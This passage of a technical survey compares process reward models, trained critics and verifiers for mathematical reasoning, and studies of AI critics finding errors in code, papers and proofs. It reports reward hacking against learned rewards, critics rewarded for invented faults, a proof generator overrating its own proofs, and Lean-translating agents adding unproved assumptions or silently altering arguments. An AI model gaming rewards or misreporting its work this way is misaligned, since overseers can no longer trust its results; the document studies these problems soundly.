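| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2024) | Prompted critic | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (2024) | Prompted critic | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | Prompted reasoning model | – | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Prompted reasoning model | – | 69.7 |

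In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs did worse than the best prompted critics and handled harder problems less well. A month later, the Qwen PRMs scored higher than GPT-4o and every open critic in the comparison, but lower than o1-mini. The Claude models of October 2026 scored about 85 on ProcessBench, well above the Qwen PRMs and GPRM.

The largest PRM's score on Hard2Verify is less than half its ProcessBench score. The two general critics without long reasoning fell even further, so the drop is not specific to PRMs. Performance on these proofs depends mostly on whether a model reasons at length. Qwen3-14B, a general reasoning model, did as well as a PRM five times its size.

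Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 78% of the flawed proofs but located the error in only 28%, and it accepted 56% of the sound ones. The reported percentages fit a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed proofs, so these scores seem to come from half the test set. With only 18 sound proofs, each one changes the acceptance rate by more than five points.

PRMs lag behind the best critics. Poor labels explain much of the difference between one PRM and another. Zheng and colleagues note that rollout labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts and may not suit steps written by other models. With the same base model and architecture, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter PRM from 28.9 to 73.5 by changing the data, so architecture alone did not hold the early PRMs back. Some of them did worse than a model never trained to judge steps. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model from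 2024, scored 38.9 on ProcessBench when shown the chain up to each step. That beat Math-Shepherd's PRM, although the Qwen model is about ten times larger.

Easier training problems probably matter too, but the evidence is mixed. The PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains only competition problems from MATH, scored 62.6 on that collection and 44.3 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. But between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B lost 16 points, GPT-4o 26 and o1-mini 11, so a well-trained PRM doesn't necessarily lose more than a critic on harder problems. Hard2Verify differs more from the training problems because most of its problems have no short final answer. Rollout labels require such an answer, and they don't penalise a missing justification if the generator can still reach it. Hard2Verify counts every unsupported claim as an error, a standard these PRMs had little chance to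 learn.

The remaining explanation is that a PRM must score each step as soon as it reaches the end of it, without reasoning first, while a critic can work through the step again, test a claimed identity on an example or look for a missing case. Zheng and colleagues suggest this as the reason for the critics' lead. Their results support it, since the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size, scored 49.3. Pandit and colleagues' finding that critics improve when they think longer also supports it.

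But a model can score well on ProcessBench without written reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't guarantee a good score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat QwQ-32B-Preview without writing any, while GPRM wrote an analysis of every step and still scored only 57.0 when its input left out later steps and earlier verdicts. Most likely, good labels can make up for a lack of reasoning on problems like those in the training data, and reasoning matters more on unfamiliar proofs. No experiment here isolates the effect, which would require training the same model on the same hard proofs with and without written reasoning.

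### Choosing among solutions

PRMs were also designed to help choose among solutions. A generator writes many solutions to a problem, and the developer keeps the one the PRM scores highest. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues' PRM beat an outcome reward model at this task. They multiplied the step scores to get a score for each solution, so one very low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. For the baker's chain in the first table, the product is 0.96 × 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.08, or about 0.035.

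The gains since then have often been small. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven collections. A majority vote was right 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 67.6% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 69.3%. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 74.7%. The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reached 68.9%, almost level with the larger PRM, although the two are 39 points apart at locating errors. This is further evidence that a model can choose solutions well without locating errors well.

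The test counts only final answers, so it can penalise a good PRM. A PRM should give a low score to a solution that has the right answer but contains a false step, yet doing so may lower its result on the test. Developers who tune PRMs on this test alone may end up with models that mainly score the answer. In four of the open PRMs the researchers examined, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This happened much less often with the Qwen PRMs.

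Scores can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 55.0% on six collections of mathematics problems when GPRM selected among eight candidates at each step. It averaged 46.8% when the standard PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, selected the steps, slightly below the 48.0% from a majority vote over eight finished solutions.

### Rewards for training a generator

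A PRM can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the generator gets credit for each good step instead of only for the final answer. This is where PRMs have met the most resistance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided against them for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, summarises the reasons given in DeepSeek's report:

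- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A reward from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the reward model then needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

A generator trained against a PRM can learn to score well without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. For R1-Zero, the first stage of the R1 project, DeepSeek relied on fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking, along with worse performance on complex reasoning, when a reward model was used for helpfulness.

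Later work answers some of these objections. Steps are easier to define for agents, because each action is a natural unit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a general model to score candidate actions. Going from one candidate per step to nine raised the success rate by 7 points on TauBench (to 55.7%) and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench (to 54.3%), two tests of agents that use tools. These results show that step scores can help an agent choose actions, but they don't show that the scores are safe to train on.

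The evidence on judging steps is mixed. The Qwen PRMs, which appeared in the same month as R1, showed that automatic labels could work well for competition mathematics, but their results on Hard2Verify suggest that DeepSeek's objection still held for harder reasoning.

The word "inevitably" now looks too strong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) with different rewards and tested it on six collections. These are averages of their reported scores:

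| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| Answer key | 43.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% |
| Conditional reward model and answer key | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as DeepSeek had warned. The conditional model did not show this problem, and its reward gave better results than the answer key. However, the experiment used only one small generator, and three of the six collections have 40 problems or fewer. On one of those three, adding the answer key to the conditional reward lowered the number of correct answers from 13 to 10 out of 30. The conditional model also depends on answer keys, because its training labels came from them. More generally, Pandit and colleagues noted in October 2025 that step rewards had brought only limited improvements over rewards for final answers.

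The kind of mistake a PRM makes may matter more than the number of mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained small generators on a narrow task about access rules, where a program could check every step exactly. Generators exploited checkers that accepted too much, while checkers that rejected too much only weakened the training signal. The paper recommends measuring a checker's errors before training against it and, if there is a choice, preferring one that is too strict. If this holds for larger models, a PRM used as a reward needs a low miss rate above all, which a high localization F1 doesn't guarantee. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 78.8% of the sound chains but failed to locate the first error in 35.2% of the flawed ones.

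## Training critics that explain their verdicts

A standard PRM scores each step without working through it first. Researchers have also trained models that write out a check of each step before judging it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls these generative PRMs, and they are also critics, since they put their findings into words. In the baker's chain, step s₁ halves the original 60 eggs. A critic might write that 40 eggs were left after Monday and that half of 40 is 20, so the step is wrong. It can still score the step, using the probability it assigns to the word "yes" or "correct" after writing the check.

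### Training data and rewards

Three methods from 2025 differ in where the example checks come from and in what the training rewards.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built ThinkPRM from models that could already reason at length, so it needed few examples. QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) checked solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept a check only if all its step verdicts matched the human labels and it wasn't too long. They then trained ThinkPRM, without a reward, to imitate 1,000 of these checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels. Training the largest version took 4.5 hours on one GPU. A small version trained on 65,000 checks that matched every step label guided a search for solutions better than one trained on 128,000 checks that only had to judge the final answer correctly.

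Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, added a program to the check. Their critic analyses the step in words, writes code to test it, reads the output and then gives a verdict. QwQ-32B (March 2025) wrote the example analyses and code, and GenPRM learned to imitate them. The step labels came from rollouts, with a change that makes them more informative. If mₜ is the share of rollouts that succeed after step t, the step counts as correct when

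mₜ / mₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.8.

Suppose 10% of rollouts succeed after a step. If 10% also succeeded before it, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the step passes, which is the right result for a sound step on a hard problem. If 90% succeeded before it, the ratio is 0.11 and the step fails. The usual rule, which accepts a step if any rollout succeeds, would probably accept the step in both cases. Zhao and colleagues then discarded every solution on which these labels disagreed with QwQ's verdicts, about 51% of the total, and trained on the remaining 23,000.

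*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, so its critic learned from its own checks instead of copying a larger model's. The critic writes four checks of each step. A check earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the step's rollout label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded checks more likely. The labels again depend on how a step changes the success rate. Producing them for the 7-billion-parameter version took about 14 days on eight GPUs, and training took another five. The researchers also had to balance the numbers of correct and wrong steps. Without this, the critic learned to call most steps correct, and its localization F1 on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

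### The gain over classifiers

GenPRM and StepWiser each compare their critic with a model trained on the same labels that gives its verdict without writing a check of the reasoning. The table shows localization F1 on ProcessBench for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Critic | No written check | Written check | Vote over eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM (April 2025) | 60.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
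| StepWiser (August 2025) | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

Written reasoning explains only part of the gains of 15 and 22 points. GenPRM's examples also passed on some of the ability of QwQ-32B, a much larger model, and StepWiser's comparison model is an ordinary classifier trained without reinforcement learning. When Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both versions, with a slightly different labelling rule, the critic scored 60.5 with written checks and 47.9 without them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 36.2 and 34.3, so written reasoning seems to help mainly when the model is already good at reasoning. The comparison is fairly direct evidence that reasoning before the verdict improves error location, although it comes from ProcessBench and not from harder proofs such as those in Hard2Verify.

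Critics that explain their verdicts have a much smaller lead over the best classifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (January 2025) scored within two points of a single GenPRM check and almost 12 points above StepWiser. GenPRM needed far less training data than the Qwen model, but it had to vote across eight checks to outscore the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Small trained critics have improved slowly since then. GPRM's best score in November 2026 was less than a point above that of a single GenPRM check.

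The code in GenPRM's checks contributed less than the written analysis. With eight votes, a version trained only on written analyses scored 78.8, one trained only on code 69.6, and the full version 80.5. A program can only test the calculation that the critic writes into it. For s₁ in the baker's chain, code that calculates 60 / 2 returns 30 and seems to confirm the step. The critic itself has to identify the right calculation, (60 − 20) / 2.

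ThinkPRM's scores are higher still, but they seem to measure whether the critic judged the whole solution correctly, which is easier than locating the error. Khalifa and colleagues prompt the critic for a yes or no on the solution, and random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench, far too high for guessing which step is wrong. On this measure, the version with 14 billion parameters scored 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, and ThinkPRM beat a classifier trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 points.

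Part of ThinkPRM's improvement came from learning to give a usable verdict. Before training, the smallest model failed to do so on 51.4% of the OlympiadBench solutions, often because it looped or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. Training reduced this to 1.4%, and the model's F1 rose from 5.0 to 76.3. The 14-billion-parameter model had less to gain because it started at 72.8, with 13.3% of its outputs unusable.

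### Right verdicts for invented reasons

All three methods score a check only by its verdicts, not by its explanation. Suppose a critic rejects s₁ because "the baker used 15 eggs on Tuesday". That objection is mistaken, because she used them on Wednesday. But s₁ is wrong for another reason, so the critic still gets full credit.

How easily a critic can reach a correct verdict with an invented fault depends on what it has to predict. With equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, a guess about a single step is right half the time. Guessing the first erroneous step in a ten-step chain is much harder. A verdict on a whole proof is the easiest to get right with an invented fault, since any objection to a flawed proof leads to the correct verdict, "flawed".

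Rollout labels mark some sound steps on hard problems as wrong. Training on these labels can reward a critic for inventing a fault in such a step, and gives it no reward for correctly explaining why the step is valid.

### A second check on the faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tackled this problem at DeepSeek in November 2025. They wanted a critic, which they call a verifier, that could judge olympiad proofs without a reference solution and serve as the reward for a proof-writing model. They trained it as follows:

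1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the output has the right format.
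3. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades.
4. The verifier trained again, with the reward from step 2 multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

Because of the multiplication, a correct score can no longer make up for an invented fault. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier scores it 0 for a made-up reason, the verifier earns 1 under the original reward but 0 under the new one, provided the meta-verifier detects that the reason is false.

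On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same, though Shao and colleagues don't give the figure. The meta-verifier awarded the grades, and the verifier was trained to earn high grades from it, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier grades highly. Grades from experts would be stronger evidence. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the second check made the explanations more trustworthy without helping the verifier recognise more flawed proofs. These results don't directly measure how well the verifier locates errors, because it describes faults in prose and scores the whole proof.

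Shao and colleagues also used the two checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this review, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault passes review, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

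Repeated analysis has the same benefit as pooling the findings of several critics. If the verifier detects a particular error in 5% of independent attempts, at least one of 64 attempts will detect it about 96% of the time. The meta-verifier can then remove the false alarms from these attempts, and checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. But it reviews only the faults that the verifier reports. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, proofs with no other flaw will get a label of 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

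### Rewarding a generator for an honest assessment

The proof-writing model had a related weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of its reward. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score, and q the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment, the reward is

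0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q.

The table shows the reward in six cases, assuming the best possible grade, q = 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (sound) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor faults) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor faults) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward when its assessment of the proof matches the verifier's. It also gets a higher reward for a sound proof with an inaccurate assessment than for a flawed proof with an accurate one, so it can't do well by writing poor proofs and reporting their flaws. Its best strategy is to find and fix faults in its draft before it answers.

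However, the reward treats the verifier's score as correct, so training favors honesty about a flaw only when the verifier detects it. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives at most 0.76, while one that calls the proof sound can receive 1.

Experts judged that the final model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds.

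Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is encouraging because human experts marked the proofs, but the contests supplied only 24 problems, and the results don't include a miss rate for the verifier. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier marked those proofs.

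### Training against planted errors

Another way to get training material is to have a second model plant errors for the critic to find. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic, turned this into a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024). One copy, the "sneaky generator", plants errors and the other is the critic. Each game has four stages:

1. The sneaky generator takes a correct step from a solution, chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to include it.
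2. Another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.
3. The critic reads the solution up to the altered step, writes a short critique and gives a verdict.
4. If the critic rejects the step, it gets +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed.

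The critic also trains on unaltered steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything. The game itself needs no human labels, but both players first trained on PRM800K.

Well-matched opponents turned out to be important. After one round of training, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding these games to the training data lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Against the original critic it won 32.5% of the time, and games from that pairing raised the score to 77.7%. (These scores show how often the critic judged a single step correctly, with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so they aren't comparable with localization F1.)

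Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors from three collections. Its average score on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% before self-play to 77.7% after two rounds. The table gives its results on the other two collections.

| Test | Wrong steps caught: before → after | Correct steps accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% → 76.9% | 67.8% → 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0% → 52.8% | 45.9% → 68.2% |

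Training on planted errors therefore seems to prepare a critic reasonably well for natural errors in ordinary short solutions. The average also rose on DeltaBench, which contains long chains by reasoning models, but only because the critic rejected fewer correct steps. It missed 47.2% of the wrong steps, up from 36.0%.

The test in stage 2 may be part of the reason. It keeps an error only if the model completing the solution never recovers from it, so the critic gets no practice on planted errors that a model can repair later, and little on missing justifications that don't affect the answer. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so their chains probably contain many repairable errors. But the critic also trained only on short solutions, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Comparing it with a critic given the same amount of extra training on natural errors would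 help.

Planting errors also makes it possible to check the critic's explanation. The sneaky generator outputs the type of error it is introducing and how it changes the step, so a trainer could compare the critique with that record and reward the critic only for finding the planted error. SPC rewards the verdict alone, so the critic can be rewarded even when the reason it gives is made up.

### Costs and checking by people

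A classifier reads a chain once and generates no text. ThinkPRM's written checks are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, while the solutions in Xiong and colleagues' study averaged 733 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter generator. If reading and writing a token take about the same computation, a written check takes roughly 2 to 8 times as much computation as a classifier of the same size. The table applies this estimate to GenPRM and the Qwen PRMs.

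| Model (2025) | Tokens written per chain | Relative computation | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0 | 1 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 1,000–5,000 | 2–8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0 | 10 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 8,000–40,000 | 12–56 | 80.5 |

These compute estimates are rough, since GenPRM also writes code and its checks may be longer than ThinkPRM's. Written checks also take more time for the same amount of computation, because a model writes tokens one at a time but can read many at once. On competition mathematics, a large classifier is therefore about as good a use of computation as a small critic that votes. The classifier suits a search that scores thousands of candidate steps.

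Critics that write explanations may be worth the extra computation on subjects they weren't trained on. Khalifa and colleagues trained both ThinkPRM and a classifier only on mathematics, then used them to choose among solutions in other fields. Selecting with ThinkPRM gave a correct solution about 8 percentage points more often than selecting with the classifier on graduate-level physics questions, and 4.5 points more often on programming problems, although the physics set had only 86 questions.

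A written verdict is also easier for a person to check. A score of 0.1 for s₁ in the baker's chain suggests an error, but the reader still has to find it. "Half of the remaining 40 eggs is 20, not 30" takes a few seconds to confirm. GenPRM's critiques also helped other models revise their solutions. After three rounds of revision, two generators' average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 51.5%, compared with 46.1% when they critiqued their own solutions. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether giving the generators only the error's location would have helped as much.

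This advantage applies mostly when the critic reports an error. When it accepts a step, there is no stated fault to test, so a person who wants to be sure has to check the step independently.

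## Errors that critics catch and people miss

People can often confirm a written objection quickly, so critics could be most useful for errors that people would have missed. To show that a critic catches more errors than a person, a study has to give both the same material and judge them by a standard that depends on neither, such as a bug that someone planted and recorded, or a test that a program passes or fails. It also has to count false alarms, because a critic that objects to every line will catch every error. The studies so far only partly meet these conditions.

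### Help with judging summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The model learned by imitating people who did the same tasks. The researchers then asked people to list all the faults they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

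People who saw a model's critiques criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without them. They may have accepted some bad objections, so the researchers also tested summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a flaw that its writer had recorded. Readers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

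The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the objections. They considered 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when readers had none. But readers with help raised more objections, so false alarms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

The experiment compares people with and without the critic's help, so it doesn't show that the critic was better than a person. In a separate comparison, people judged the model's critiques helpful less often than human critiques. The readers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the model may have helped partly by pointing them to passages they had skipped.

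### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared a critic with human reviewers directly. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code:

1. A contractor edited a subtle bug into code by ChatGPT and described it as if reporting it in a code review. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly.
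2. Contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it.
4. In use, a search generated 28 critiques and chose one by its reward plus a bonus for each problem it listed. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs and invented more.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT pointed this out, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which is hardly a fault.

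The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per item. Humans and models reviewed the same code, and their reviews were judged against the contractors' descriptions of the bugs. An earlier critic had sometimes missed the chosen bugs, which should have made the test harder for the critics, although CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind. McAleese and colleagues don't claim that CriticGPT would beat the best people. Their reviewers wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant Python libraries.

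CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A person working with CriticGPT was about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, mostly by deleting some of its comments. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the joint critique to an unaided person's in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's own critique to an unaided person's in 62.8%. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the joint result as people with help outperforming those without it "60% of the time", but this figure measures how often contractors preferred the joint critique, not how many bugs it found. A human reviewer had already caught every natural bug in this test, so the test can't show what people miss.

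The researchers next ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases rated it substantially lower because of the problem. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic therefore probably found faults that the first reviewers had missed. But the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some of the second reviewers.

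A less prominent experiment by McAleese and colleagues set a stricter standard. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code. One solution had passed the test suite and the other had failed. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help the contractors. False alarms count against the critic in this design, because an invented bug in the working solution can mislead the contractor. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, but an early version of the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

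### Mistakes in published papers

Much stronger models have since checked work that had already passed human review. In December 2025, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues) used a checker based on GPT-5 (August 2025) on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. One GPT-5 call looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations, and a second reviewed the list to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

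The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as mistakes. They considered 86 of these substantive and the rest minor. One confirmed mistake was in a proof about a neural network that converts graphs into numerical representations. The paper claimed that two different graphs always get different representations. Its proof assumed that two graphs had the same representation and concluded that their final nodes must match one by one. But the network combines the values at those nodes without keeping track of which node each value came from, so equal representations show only that the two collections of values are equal. In the same way, two classes can have identical lists of exam marks without having any pupils in common.

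In another case, a paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. A reviewer who didn't know the dataset would have had little chance of noticing the error. A model trained on a broad literature can therefore catch errors that careful reading alone would miss.

These mistakes had survived peer review, but that is weaker evidence that people miss them than a direct comparison would be. Peer reviewers have limited time, also judge novelty and importance, and may not report a misprint they notice. The researchers judged the flags themselves, and they drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported a substantive mistake. The share of correct flags would probably be lower in papers with fewer mistakes.

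The 83.2% is the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right. To measure recall, the share of mistakes it finds, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them on average. It found 66.7% of the errors in mathematics and 53.8% of the wrong cross-references.

If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. The checker would find 3.9 of them, miss 2.6, and raise about 0.8 false alarms. This is only a rough illustration, because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

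Critics scored much lower on a harder test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter recent machine learning papers so that a key claim no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes. Given one of the 713 altered papers, a critic listed the passages most likely to contain an error. The table shows how often, in November 2025, the planted error was among the critic's top three or top ten passages.

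| Critic (2025) | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 found fewer of the errors planted in FLAWS than of those planted by Bianchi and colleagues, which included simple ones such as wrong calculations and misprinted formulas. FLAWS also gives no credit for finding a genuine mistake that was already in the paper. Even so, a reader who checked all ten of GPT-5's suggestions for each paper would have missed the planted error in about six papers out of ten. No people searched the same papers, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. However, Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

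A critic may also miss errors because its prompt doesn't tell it to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review papers containing 145 planted errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check claims. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

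### What mathematicians have found with critics

In mathematics, a critic can sometimes support its objection with a counterexample, which anyone with the necessary knowledge can check. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

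One of the papers was his own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of one theorem described certain maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. The error was real and the journal's review had missed it, but his co-author had noticed it a few months before the model did. Specialists often know about mistakes that nobody has corrected in print.

Five correct flags out of five are encouraging, but a critic whose flags are right only 60% of the time would still get all five right in about 8% of such samples. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. He values the method mainly because a specific objection, such as that a lemma fails for n = 2, may take minutes to check, while verifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

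### What a proof checker forces into view

Translating a proof into Lean exposes errors in a different way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A translator can't complete such a proof while any step lacks support, so gaps appear even if nobody suspects an error.

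Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind. That October, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated it into a form that a computer can check in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy.

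The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), explains two of these errors. One lemma stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity was 1 when the equation required 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality repaired the lemma, but a later argument had relied on the equation, so the team had to rework that too.

The most substantial problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The proof assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family always produced simple groups from the same family. The agents found that, starting from the group PSL₂(49), the operation can produce a simple group outside that family. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was flawed. Axiom's team proved it by another route.

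Lean exposed the doubtful claims by requiring a justification for every premise, and the AI agents then found the counterexamples. A failed proof attempt alone could not have shown that the claims were false, because an attempt can also fail when a true claim is hard to prove or badly translated. People can also discover such errors without a language model. Wheeler (2024), in a forum post on *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, quotes a report that the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir came across an error while translating an old proof for a computer to check.

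Lean can also accept a proof that doesn't establish what its readers think it does. According to 机器之心, Axiom's agents repeatedly added unproved assumptions to the statements they had to prove. Lean accepted the results because they followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes how an AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. A correct Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written one is correct, because the translator may have repaired an error without reporting it, as some prompted critics do when they read a flawed proof.

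Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 came with such code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. This is only weak evidence that Lean would have caught the sign error, because that one error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

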